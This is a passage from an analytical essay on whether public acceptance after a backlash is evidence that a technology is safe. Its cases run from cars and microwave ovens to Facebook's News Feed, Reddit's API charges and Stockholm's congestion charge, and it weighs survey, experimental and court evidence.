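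Acceptance here came from novelty and advertising, and it lasted about thirty years. Customers probably approved sincerely, but they were judging how entertaining the machine was and how reassuring the fitting felt. A child can't feel an X-ray, so nothing about the experience would have prompted a complaint.

### The car in American cities

The harm done by cars was easy to see. In *Street Rivals*, Norton (2007) estimates that traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode for which Norton was interviewed, puts the toll at 17,000 to 18,000 a year by 1923 and reports that half the pedestrians killed in cities were under 16. Cities held parades and built monuments for the dead children, and mothers who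 had lost a child received a white star.

The people who objected to cars were parents, pedestrians, newspaper editors, judges and many police officers. They regarded the street as a public place where people could walk and children could play, and they blamed any driver who went faster than a horse for the consequences. They were largely right in predicting more deaths if nobody restrained drivers, and a Philadelphia judge was largely right in predicting that children would soon have no rights in the street.

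The protest came close to changing the product. In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati, over a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and their allies paid for a large campaign against the law, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. The vote still frightened the industry, because a car that couldn't go fast would lose much of its advantage over the alternatives. In a national survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs favoured such devices and 161 opposed them.

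The car industry and its supporters then tried to shift the blame to pedestrians. Motoring clubs and local safety campaigns popularized the term "jaywalker", meaning someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. A "jay" was a country bumpkin. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed mid-block, and in a New York parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown dressed as a jaywalker. Los Angeles brought in a strict traffic code in January 1925, after its automobile club had prepared the public with radio talks. Police there mostly whistled at offenders instead of arresting them, because onlookers' laughter worked better than a fine.

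The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented most large manufacturers, sent newspapers blank accident forms, collected the completed ones, and sent back figures on who was at fault. Norton found that George Graham, the manufacturer behind the plan, had announced before any forms came back that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. Within months, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90% of accidents. In five large newspapers, more articles used the word in 1924 than in all the years up to 1922 combined.

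Historians disagree about how much this campaign mattered. Some argue that Americans preferred to drive and rebuilt their cities accordingly. The Cincinnati vote partly supports this view, since a seven-to-one defeat is hard to attribute entirely to advertising. Norton also acknowledges that the friendly coverage in the *Los Angeles Times* may have reflected what its readers already thought. There is very strong evidence that the industry tried to shift the blame, but weaker evidence that this changed people's minds, because cars were also becoming more common and useful during the same years.

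Some of what looked like acceptance of the car was self-protection. The Los Angeles code let pedestrians stop traffic at unsignalled crossings by raising a hand, but the city's main newspaper observed that nobody used this right because nobody believed the cars would stop. People who kept to the pavement for that reason had not necessarily accepted the car. Pedestrians suffered much of the harm as bystanders.

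Pedestrians continued to die after the anger had faded. In 2002, when Americans owned well over 200 million motor vehicles, 4,808 pedestrians died (University of Virginia, 2006), far fewer than the roughly 13,000 implied by the figures for 1923. The fall may be due partly to safer roads and vehicles and partly to children no longer playing in the street. People had accepted the car decades before deaths fell to that level, and they no longer put up monuments in response to several thousand deaths a year.

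### The microwave oven

The microwave oven grew out of wartime radar, and the first commercial model appeared in 1947. Fears about it spread when affordable countertop versions reached American kitchens in the late 1960s. In 1968, ovens at an army hospital were reported to be leaking radiation, and many of them had faulty door locks. *The Other Kitchen Debate* (Gamber, 2022) recounts that government scientists tested a random sample of ovens the next year and found that about a third leaked more than a proposed federal standard would allow. By the end of 1970, further tests had cleared most models, and officials blamed poor maintenance for the leaks.

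The standard took effect in 1971 and still applies. It limits leakage to 5 milliwatts per square centimetre throughout an oven's life, measured about two inches from the surface. The intensity falls steeply with distance, so a cook across the kitchen receives only a small fraction of that. Critics objected to allowing any leakage. *Microwave Ovens Cooking with Your Fingers Crossed*, an article on the Alicia Patterson Foundation's site, suggested calling the rule a "malfunction standard" and noted that the limit was half of a ten-milliwatt guideline then in use, which left a thin margin if the guideline was wrong.

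In April 1973 the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated microwave ovens "Not Recommended". Every model it tested let some radiation escape, and a paper towel caught in the door made the leak worse. The magazine cited evidence that prolonged exposure caused cataracts in people and reduced testicular function in laboratory animals. Its publisher, Consumers Union, explained in a later article, *Is Microwave Leakage Hazardous*, that it had found no firm guide to what level was safe and so couldn't recommend any of the ovens.

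The magazine's most striking figure was misleading. It reported that the American limit was 500 times higher than the Soviet one, but the American rule limited leakage measured close to the oven, while the Soviet rule limited a person's exposure. The magazine noted that the two weren't strictly comparable, but some newspapers repeated the figure without that warning.

Other critics predicted much more harm. Milton Zaret, an ophthalmologist, told a Senate committee in 1973 that microwaves and similar radiation threatened the entire population with cataracts, heart disease, mental illness and arthritis, among other things. His evidence included the eye of a woman who had a cataract and whose only known exposure came from a leaky oven, but one case can't show that the oven caused it. A scientist from Raytheon, which made ovens and weapons, replied that the hazard was about the same as the risk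 of getting a tan from moonlight. The head of the federal radiation bureau defended the standard but admitted that nobody in the United States had studied the effects of long exposure to low levels of radiation.

Fear of microwave ovens grew in 1976, when the US government acknowledged that the Soviet Union had been beaming microwaves at the American embassy in Moscow. The press reported cancer and blood disorders among the staff. A State Department doctor testified the following year that investigators had not established any radiation-related illness there, but by then news stories were discussing the embassy and microwave ovens together.

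People bought microwave ovens anyway. Sales overtook those of gas stoves, and a 1976 Consumers Union survey suggested that buyers knew about the possible risks. *Business Week* partly blamed a slump in 1978 on *The Zapping of America*, a book by the journalist Paul Brodeur that accused officials and weapons makers of a cover-up. The slump didn't last. Regulation had helped, since the government by then required warning labels about damaged doors. Many home economists, a good number of them employed by manufacturers, had also helped by teaching microwave cooking and assuring people that it was safe. Prices also fell. Gamber adds that the fear faded along with the Cold War, and that the question of long-term risk was dropped without being fully resolved.

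After half a century of microwave ovens in kitchens, nobody has established that leakage from an intact oven harms its users. Microwaves can heat tissue, but unlike X-rays they don't have enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. The FDA's *Microwave Ovens* warns users about a more ordinary danger, water that overheats without bubbling and then erupts from the cup. A few people still worry about radiation. Sprague, of the radiation safety office at the University of California, Berkeley, writes that most concerns come from employees who have damaged an oven, read an article about electromagnetic fields, or fallen ill and suspected the oven.

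Official reassurances about leaded petrol in 1926 and microwave ovens in 1973 were similar. Both times, experts saw no reason for a ban but admitted that they didn't know what years of low exposure would do. The public kept buying both products, so consumer acceptance didn't indicate which one would turn out to be dangerous.

| | Early reaction | Harm | When it became measurable | Why people accepted it |
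|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaded petrol** | Alarm from the press, doctors and unions | Deaths among workers, then widespread lead exposure | 1924 for workers, about fifty years later for the public | Official clearance, then forgetting |
| **Shoe-shop X-ray** | Almost no objection | Injuries to staff; harm to customers unknown | Late 1940s, when investigators measured doses | Novelty and advertising, until regulators stepped in |
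| **City car** | Public anger | Over 210,000 US deaths in the 1920s | Immediately | Usefulness, persuasion and fear of being hit |
| **Microwave oven** | Widespread fear | None established from leakage in intact ovens | Leakage measurable from the late 1960s | Usefulness, regulation, persuasion and fading fear |

Acceptance arrived in harmful and harmless cases alike.

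## What followed user revolts on online platforms

Platform companies count their users every day, so it is much easier to find out whether people stayed with a website after a protest than whether pedestrians ever accepted the car, but no easier to find out whether the change hurt anyone. Facebook users kept using News Feed after their revolt against it in September 2006, and people often cite this as proof that users get over things. Twenty years later, courts and researchers are still arguing about whether feeds like it do harm, but most of that argument is unrelated to the protesters' complaints.

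### The News Feed revolt

Before 5 September 2006, Facebook users who wanted to know what a friend was doing had to visit the friend's profile and work out what had changed. That day, without warning, Facebook gave every user a homepage with a constantly updated list of what their friends had done on the site. A second feature, Mini-Feed, listed each user's recent actions on their own profile. Internet News' *Facebook Faithful Protest Changes* gave the example of a friend whose relationship status had gone from "in an open relationship" to "it's complicated". Anyone allowed to see the profile could already have found this out by visiting it, but Facebook now showed it on friends' homepages.

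A student named Benjamin Parr started a group called Students Against Facebook News Feed. Parr told the Harvard Crimson that it was done on a whim. Facebook had a little over 9 million members at the time, and several news reports recorded how fast the group grew:

| Date in September 2006 | Members of the protest group | Share of 9 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, evening | Nearly 100,000 | 1% |
| 6th | 284,000 | 3% |
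| 8th | Over 500,000 | 6% |
| 10th | Over 744,000 | 8% |

The first count comes from *Facebook Users Revolt, Facebook Replies* (Arrington, 2006) and the third from Internet News' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem* (2006). The other two come from Teller's report in the Crimson, *Facebook.com News Feeds Cause Dissent*. At a tenth-anniversary discussion, one member of the original team recalled a larger number, a protest group of more than a million when they woke up after the launch (Ingram, 2016, *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*).

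Even the lower numbers are hard to interpret, because they partly reflect how well the News Feed spread word of the protest. When someone joined the group, their friends could see this in the feed and join too. The blog post *Facebook Eating Crow* (2006) reproduces in full an open letter in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, acknowledged this and said he was glad the feed had "highlighted all these groups". Joining was also easy. On the evening when the protest group passed 744,000 members, a group called the "Largest Facebook Group Ever" claimed 857,087.

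Some complaints were about clutter. One Harvard student told Teller that people had liked Facebook because it was simple, and another said the feed got in the way of people's profiles. The more serious complaint was that the feed exposed users' information to others. Arrington thought this complaint was mistaken because the feed showed people only what they could have seen the day before. He also thought users would have protested loudly if Facebook had tried to remove a feed they already had.

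The researcher danah boyd took the complaint more seriously. In *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck*, boyd (2008) accepts that the information was already accessible with some effort, but argues that a sense of exposure and invasion disturbed people. In an essay written during the protest, boyd called privacy "an experience that people have, not a state of data" (summarized in Joho the Blog's *danah on Facebook and privacy*, 2006). This seems right, at least as an account of what changed. Facebook kept the same permissions but removed the effort of looking. Before the change, several hundred acquaintances might have had permission to look up a student's break-up, but few would have bothered, and the student could reasonably have relied on that.

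Zuckerberg's first reply, titled "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you.", came on the evening of the launch and didn't help. The open letter of 8 September was much more apologetic ("We really messed this one up") and came with a new privacy page, which engineers had spent two days building. According to Facebook (2006), users could now stop the feeds from reporting particular actions, such as adding a friend, commenting on a photo, removing a relationship status or leaving a group. They could also remove the times from their Mini-Feed. Facebook listed things it would never report, including whose profiles a person looked at and which friend requests they rejected. But users couldn't turn the feeds off altogether (Privacy International, *Facebook introduces News Feed*).

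Facebook use then rose. Adweek's *Facebook numbers booming since Feeds launch* cites data from the web-traffic service Alexa showing that page views, which had been flat all year, grew by more than 40% in a month. *Facebook Feeds*, a CCCOnline textbook chapter, reports that the number of subscribers nearly doubled by the start of the next semester. By 2016, more than 1.5 billion people were using the feed every day.

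The feed may not have caused all of the early growth. American students were returning to college in September, and on 26 September Facebook, previously limited to members of certain schools and workplaces, opened to anyone with an email address. The figures are good evidence that the protest didn't drive users away in large numbers, but weaker evidence that people joined because of the feed. They also don't show whether users stayed because they had grown to like the feed or because their friends were there. The feed that users accepted also differed from the one they had protested against, because it included the new controls.

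### Whether the feed did harm

The protesters' prediction that the feed would expose people to unwanted attention is almost impossible to check. The feed very probably embarrassed some people and may have helped some stalkers, but nobody seems to have counted such cases or compared them with what people could already do by clicking through profiles.

The court ruling closest to the 2006 complaint came in October 2026, when New Mexico judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion. Mathew wrote that Facebook had promised users that they controlled their data, and that this "was false" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Jurors had found 43,899,720 violations of the state's consumer protection law, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. The maximum total was about $219 billion, which the judge reduced (Hendricks, 2026, *'No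 corporation is too powerful'*). Meta says it will win on appeal.

Zuckerberg had promised users control in the 2006 letter too, so the protesters' distrust seems more justified in hindsight. But New Mexico sued after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, harvested Facebook data to target advertisements in the 2016 election. The case was about what the company told people, not about friends reading about each other's break-ups. The size of the penalty reflects the number of violations, so it is a poor measure of how much anyone suffered.

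Most of the later criticism of feeds is about mental health and politics, which hardly figured in the 2006 protest. By then the feed had also changed from a report of what users' friends had done. Facebook had filled it with news, videos and advertisements, and used software to choose what each person saw first. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, lists the News Feed with thalidomide, drones and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as a technology that had effects its makers didn't intend.

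#### Paying people to leave

The most direct evidence on mental health comes from experiments that paid people to deactivate their accounts. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want for staying off the site for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen group to do so just before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They became less politically polarized but knew less about the news. Their reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread).

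Before the 2020 presidential election, a larger experiment with about 35,000 people compared users who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with users who left for only the first week. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025) reports that emotional well-being improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. People over 35 gained most from leaving Facebook, and women under 25 gained most from leaving Instagram.

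These effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. According to PetaPixel, the gains are 15 to 22% of what established psychological treatments typically achieve, which is still a modest benefit for giving up a major social network.

But an average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that 6% of people improved by a whole standard deviation while everyone else stayed the same. With a billion users, the second possibility would mean a lot of unhappy people. The experiments recruited adults for a few weeks, so they also have trouble detecting harm that builds up over years or falls on children. Nor can they show what life would be like if nobody had the network, because participants left it while their friends kept using it.

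After four weeks off Facebook, participants used it less, and the payment they wanted for staying off it fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual methods may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. If a month's break can change how much people want a product, their earlier use was partly habit, and a company should be careful about treating it as approval.

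#### Changing the feed instead

Deactivation removes messages, groups and birthday reminders along with the feed, so researchers can't tell which of them caused the effect. They can narrow down the cause by leaving people on the platform and changing the order of the posts they see. During the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give randomly chosen users a feed with the newest posts first, instead of one ranked by Meta's software. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook, and more than 20,000 on Instagram. Over three months, those with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge and polarization didn't change significantly.

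The experiment is fairly strong evidence that switching off the ranking for three months doesn't make people less polarized, but weak evidence that ranking is harmless in general. Critics later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed probably had less of it than usual during the experiment.

A more targeted change to the feed had an effect in a smaller experiment on X (formerly Twitter). Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 people and used a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down their feeds. Within ten days, this shifted participants' feelings about the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. So what a feed promotes can affect users' politics, at least a little and for a short time. Neither experiment compared having a feed with having none,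 which was the choice Facebook's users faced in 2006.

#### What juries and settlements add

Courts judge individual cases, and the plaintiffs may have suffered far more than the average user. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of Kaley, a young woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. The jury blamed the companies for her depression and anxiety and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

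The companies deny the link. Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July.

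Few other cases have got that far. In August Meta agreed to settle with 47 states for $17 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. It promised to set a hard cap on children's daily use, stop sending them notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. The second Los Angeles trial, brought by two teenagers, began in late October. They blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for habits that had started when they were small children, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). TikTok, YouTube and Meta had settled with both teenagers by 30 October. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on 2 November, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported, so the jury never gave a verdict.

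A company might settle because it expects to lose or because trials are expensive and embarrassing. The March verdict is better evidence of harm, but it concerns one person, whose case lawyers and the court chose from thousands as a test. The verdict is compatible with the experiments because a product can have very little effect on the average adult and still seriously harm some children.

Even if the worst of these allegations are true, the 2006 protest wouldn't count as a correct prediction. The protesters objected to other people looking at them, while the teenagers in Los Angeles said they couldn't stop looking. A tally of backlashes and harms should therefore include the News Feed twice, once for exposure and once for mental health. Exposure drew a large backlash, followed by a harm that nobody measured. There was hardly any backlash over mental health, so if that harm is real, it was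 a silent one, like the harm from shoe-shop X-rays.

### When users threaten to leave

In 2006, about 10% of Facebook's users threatened to delete their accounts or boycott the site, according to Ruchi Sanghvi, a member of the News Feed team. We have no good count of how many did. Reddit users made similar threats in 2023, and researchers were able to check whether they followed through.

Reddit is a collection of forums run by volunteer moderators. For years it gave outside developers free access to its data, which they used to build phone apps for reading the site. In April 2023 it announced that it would charge for this access, mainly because AI companies had been training language models on users' comments without paying. The outside apps couldn't afford the price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests. The largest, Apollo, had about 900,000 daily users. Moderators closed thousands of forums in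 protest, and at one point the site crashed. Reddit kept the charges, and the apps stopped working on 1 July.

Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rehab*, identified 9,125 people who had posted in the forums devoted to six of the apps. They collected more than 5 million of these people's comments from across Reddit, from January to November 2023, and compared the four months before the protest and shutdown with the four months after:

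| | February–May | August–November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App users commenting or posting each day | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
| Their comments each day | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| Those who had threatened to leave, active each day | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| All users active each day in ten popular forums | 127,200 | 126,725 | No significant change |

People who had said they would leave were about twice as likely to do so as app users in general, though more than half of them stayed. On 30 June, 331 people in the sample made their last comment, compared with about six on a normal day.

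The 22% probably overstates the effect of the shutdown. At the ordinary rate of six departures a day, about 1,100 of the 9,125 users, or about an eighth, would have left in any half-year. The study had no comparison group of similar users whose apps kept working, so it could not separate these departures from those the shutdown caused. It also left out people who read Reddit without posting.

The study found no loss of activity across Reddit as a whole, but a small loss could have gone undetected. By the study's estimates, the outside apps had about 1.8 million daily users, or 2.5% of Reddit's 73 million. If 22% of those app users left, Reddit's daily total would fall by about half a percent. Activity in the ten forums varied so much from day to day that even a 2% fall would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The data do rule out the collapse that many observers had predicted.

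Reddit stood to lose little money, because the outside apps didn't show its advertisements. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that Reddit gained $16–18 million a year from users who switched to the official app. They also suspect the protest looked bigger than it was. Moderators could close entire forums, so a fairly small group with its own grievances could disrupt the site for millions of people who didn't care which app they used.

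Users often lost the bookmarks, lists and settings stored in their old app when they switched. This harm was small, and nobody appears to have measured anything worse.

A far smaller share of users petitioned against Snapchat's redesign than had joined the group against the News Feed, but Snapchat's users did more damage to the company. In early 2018 the messaging app put friends' posts in among private messages and moved celebrities and publishers elsewhere. More than 1.2 million people, equal to about 0.6% of the app's daily users, signed a petition to bring back the old layout.

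This time use fell, from 191 million daily Snapchat users in the first quarter of 2018 to 188 million in the second and 186 million in the third. Snap blamed the first drop mainly on the redesign. An earlier study cited by Waltenberger and colleagues found that people in effect had to learn the app from scratch, and the app's ratings fell sharply. Snap reversed part of the change in spring 2018. Daily users rose to 203 million by the second quarter of 2019, helped by a rebuilt Android app and very popular face filters.

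Nobody has shown that Snapchat's 2018 layout harmed users beyond annoying them. The lawsuit that Snap settled in November 2026 alleged that the app's design was addictive and caused depression and eating disorders. Those claims have no obvious connection to where the app put people's messages in 2018. For both Snapchat and Facebook, the complaint that set off the mass protests was different from the one that later reached a jury trial.

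### Features that companies withdrew

Facebook's next privacy revolt went worse for the company. In November 2007 it launched Beacon, an advertising system that showed users' purchases and other activity on outside websites to their friends. A small notice let users stop each announcement, but it soon disappeared, and Facebook took a lack of response as consent. One man bought a diamond ring online as a surprise for his wife, and Facebook announced the purchase to her and hundreds of others.

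The campaign group MoveOn gathered more than 50,000 people in a Facebook group protesting Beacon, about one in a thousand of the site's more than 50 million users. Facebook soon made Beacon ask for permission, and in December Zuckerberg apologized again and let users switch it off. Meanwhile, a security researcher had found that Beacon sent Facebook information about people's activities even when they had declined to share it. Users sued in 2008, and the following year Facebook agreed to close Beacon and pay $9.5 million, much of it to set up a privacy foundation.

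Google made a similar mistake in February 2010 with Buzz, a social network built into Gmail, its email service. To save users the trouble of finding friends, Buzz automatically connected them to the people they wrote to most, and by default it showed the list on their public profiles. Thousands of people complained, including some whose contacts were patients, former spouses or their employer's competitors. Google changed this within days. It paid $8.5 million to settle a lawsuit, and in 2011 it settled deception charges brought by the US Federal Trade Commission under terms that required outside privacy audits for twenty years. It closed Buzz later that year.

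The News Feed showed people information they already had permission to see, while Facebook's Beacon and Google's Buzz disclosed things their users had never put on a profile. Facebook's success in waiting out the 2006 protest therefore doesn't show that the two companies should have waited out the later ones. Anyone could have seen this difference by looking at how the products worked, without waiting to see how many people joined a protest group or whether they calmed down.

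The evidence of harm from Beacon and Buzz is still limited. It establishes that the products disclosed private information and includes a few vivid stories about the consequences, but it doesn't show how many people lost a job, a relationship or their safety as a result. The settlements didn't require anyone to find out, and no one could study the products after they closed.

Meta's Instagram image feature offers even less to study, because it lasted less than a week after arriving in July 2026 with a new model called Muse Image. Lacsina, in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*, describes how screenshots spread across Instagram, Threads and X as users asked whether they had ever agreed to let strangers use their photographs. Meta replied that its existing privacy controls applied, much as Facebook had when defending the News Feed. Privacy advocates answered,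 much as boyd had, that a control doesn't help if most people don't understand it.

Meta then paused the feature, saying it wanted more time to refine it, and left open whether the feature would return. There is no reliable count of the protesters and no record of what strangers did with the pictures. Stan mentions an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted only a day, which would be even harder to assess.

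### Protest size against what came after

These six cases show that a company can't predict its likely losses from the size of a protest. The group against Facebook's News Feed included about 8% of all members, yet the site grew. The petition against Snapchat's redesign had signatures equal to about 0.6% of daily users, and Snapchat lost nearly 3% of its daily users within six months. Beacon drew the smallest protest of the three and was the only one of the products to close. Six hand-picked cases can't rule out a relationship between protest size and losses, and group membership and petition signatures are only roughly comparable.

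The size of a protest was no better a guide to harm. The largest protest, relative to the number of users, was against a product that disclosed nothing new, while Beacon and Buzz, which did publish private information, drew smaller ones. The six cases can't be ranked by harm any further, because nobody measured how badly the products people protested against affected them.

The gap is widest for the features that companies withdrew. Of the six, Beacon, Buzz and the Instagram tool probably drew the best-founded complaints, and they also have the shortest histories. Leaving them out of a count would probably make protests look less informative than they are.

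| | Complaint | Company's response | Later use | Later evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **News Feed, 2006** | Exposure to friends, clutter | Apology and privacy controls in three days; feed kept | Over 1.5 billion daily users by 2016 | Exposure never measured; small average effects of Facebook on well-being; a jury verdict on Instagram and YouTube under appeal |
| **Beacon, 2007** | Purchases announced to friends | Permission, then an off switch; closed after a lawsuit | Ended in 2009 | Private information disclosed; consequences unmeasured |
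| **Google Buzz, 2010** | Email contacts made public | Changed within days; closed after legal settlements | Ended in 2011 | Private information disclosed; consequences unmeasured |
| **Snapchat redesign, 2018** | Confusing layout | Partly reversed | Fell from 191 to 186 million daily users, then rose to 203 million | None known from the layout |
| **Reddit charges, 2023** | Loss of outside apps | No retreat | 22% fewer active app users; no detectable fall overall | Lost bookmarks and settings; nothing worse measured |
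| **Instagram AI images, 2026** | Photographs used without clear consent | Paused within a week | None after the pause | No record to examine |

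## Finding out why a protest died down

A protest like the one against Facebook's News Feed can fade for several reasons. Users may grow used to the change or find it useful, or the company may fix what upset them. Some may stay only because their friends do, and others may still dislike the change but decide that complaining is pointless.

These explanations have different implications for harm. If people discovered a benefit, their approval is some evidence that they are better off, at least in ways they can notice. If the company repaired a fault, the product is probably safer than before, and the protesters were probably right about the earlier version. But people can get used to a product (habituation), find it too hard to leave unless others do too (lock-in), or give up hope of changing it (resignation) whether or not it harms them. If protests against harmful and harmless products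 die down equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the end of a protest is no evidence of whether the product is harmful.

### Getting used to it, or finding it useful

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to cross a cordon around the inner city, at a price that depended on the time of day. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised that there would be no road tolls. The party then needed the Greens' support to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial in return. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked residents how they would vote in a referendum on the charge:

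| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge made permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge well established | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge well established | 68% |

Seeing the charge work does not seem to fully explain why people came to support it. Traffic across the cordon fell by about 22% and congestion by 30 to 50%, much more than anyone had expected, but Eliasson found that belief in these benefits rose only a little when the trial began. By 2010 that belief was back to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

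Self-interest doesn't explain the change either. Among car owners who often paid the charge, support rose from 15% to 53%. Support dipped and recovered in the same way among people without cars, who had nothing to pay.

The protest may have died down because the charge turned out less bad than people had feared. The crowded trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures they expected didn't happen. Relief may have softened opposition among some drivers who paid, but Eliasson doubts that it could have produced such a large and lasting rise in support among people the charge barely affected.

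The remaining explanations have less to do with what the charge did. People may prefer whatever they have now, and so would resist the charge when it was new and later resist losing it. Eliasson favours another explanation, in which most people had no settled view of road pricing and borrowed one from a subject they already cared about, such as taxes or the environment. The fight over the trial made the charge a moral issue, and even people it didn't affect turned against it. After the fight ended, the charge became a dull technical matter. This explanation fits the surveys, though Eliasson admits it is partly speculation.

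An earlier paper that Eliasson co-wrote, *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012), gave the charge's results more credit. It concluded that public support was based on real and perceived effects on traffic, along with people's environmental and political attitudes. The two papers can be reconciled. In any given year, people who believed the charge had large benefits were much more likely to support it, so belief helps to explain who supported the charge. It doesn't explain why support also grew over time, both among people who believed in large benefits and among those who didn't.

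Some kind of experience with the congestion charge probably did change attitudes in Stockholm. Researchers found that people in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, had attitudes much like those in Stockholm before the trial. The three populations had similar views on the environment and other relevant subjects, so those views are unlikely to explain why attitudes in Stockholm later differed.

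If approval rises because people have found a benefit, it should rise most among those who received it, whereas if people have merely got used to the change, it should rise about as much among those who gained nothing. By this test, the rise in support for Stockholm's congestion charge looks more like habituation, or a change in what the charge stood for, than the discovery of a benefit. The test is imperfect because the surveys asked about effects on congestion, and someone who saw none might still have valued cleaner air or the revenue.

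Researchers have to record opinions as they change, because people are bad at recalling them later. The share of residents intending to vote yes rose by 19 percentage points between 2005 and 2006, and in 2006, 29% said they had become more positive that year. When the 2007 survey asked about the same period, only 13% said so. Drivers also underestimated how much they had changed their behaviour, with answers implying that they had cut their trips across the cordon by 5 to 10% when private trips had fallen by about 30%. A company that asks users years later why they came to accept a redesign should expect similarly unreliable answers.

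Traffic counts were therefore much better evidence of the charge's effects than public approval was. Early delight can also fade with familiarity, which causes problems in product trials.

### Repairing the fault

A protest may also fade because somebody fixed what people were complaining about. The later safety record then applies to the changed product. For example, American producers made bacon with less nitrite after 1978, so the safety record since then is for the lower-nitrite bacon.

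The first thing to check is when the protesters' complaint was addressed. In Stockholm, the most persistent argument against the congestion charge was that it lacked democratic legitimacy because the mayor had broken a promise. A referendum in September 2006 partly addressed this, with 53% of valid votes in favour of keeping the charge. The parties that had opposed the charge then took power, reintroduced it, and earmarked the revenue for a motorway bypass. Eliasson thinks this reassured motorists that driving a car was acceptable.

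Support rose from 53% to 65% over this period, while belief in the charge's benefits stayed the same, which fits repair fairly well. The comparable rise was closer to 9 points, because the 2007 survey covered only the city of Stockholm, where support usually ran about 3 points higher than in the whole county. The earlier 19-point jump came before both the referendum and the revenue deal, so neither can have caused it.

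A company can run a better test than a city by giving the repair to a randomly chosen group of users first. If the repair is responsible for the decline, complaints should fall in that group and continue among other users. If complaints fall at the same rate in both groups, time or familiarity is probably responsible. Facebook gave its News Feed controls to everyone at once, so nobody could make this comparison.

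Fixing what users complained about may not remove the harm. For example, when Facebook made Beacon ask permission, Beacon was also collecting data on people who declined, and no one could have learned this from a fall in complaints.

### Being unable to leave alone

Someone who quits a social network loses contact with the people who stay, so continued use might mean only that quitting alone is worse than staying. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separates a user's wish to have an app from the wish not to be left out. The researchers' 2026 policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, gives the main figures.

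The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while their fellow students kept using it. They then drew a random offer, and a student could receive it only if it was at least as much as they had asked for. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because someone who would quit for $40 but asked for $60 would miss out on an offer of $50.

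The researchers also asked for a price if other participants at the university were receiving offers to quit, and for the value of having all of them, including the student, deactivate together:

| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others also get offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
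| Share who would rather everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

The average user would have paid to get rid of TikTok, provided that everyone else on campus lost it too. But on the usual measure, about 90% of users valued the apps, and a company looking at that figure, or at how often students opened TikTok, would conclude that they were glad to have it.

The TikTok figures also give a rough dollar estimate of the harm of being left out. Quitting alone would leave the average student user $55 worse off than now, while having everyone quit would leave the same student $24 better off. The student is off TikTok in both cases, so the $79 difference comes entirely from other people's use. The equivalent difference for Instagram is $53.

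Users who wanted a shared shutdown most often said they kept using the apps because they feared missing out. This was the main reason for 40% of such TikTok users and 76% of such Instagram users. Only 5% of the students said they would prefer a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

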